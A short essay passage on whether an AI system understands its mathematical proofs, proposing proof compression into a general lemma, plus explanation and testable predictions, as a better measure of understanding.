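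A better test would be whether a system can shorten its own proof. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof is easier to comprehend when it is short relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Suppose a 100,000-line proof repeats the same 200-line argument 500 times with small changes. Stating the argument once as a general lemma and applying it in one line each time would reduce the proof to 700 lines. This requires noticing what the 500 arguments have in common, and seeing such connections is close to what many philosophers mean by understanding.

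Compression isn't enough to show understanding, because Zagier's proof is one sentence long and still puzzles people who have checked it. A system that understood its proof should also be able to explain why the lemma was worth looking for and predict which similar theorems the same idea would prove. Mathematicians could check those predictions without judging whether the explanation merely sounded good.
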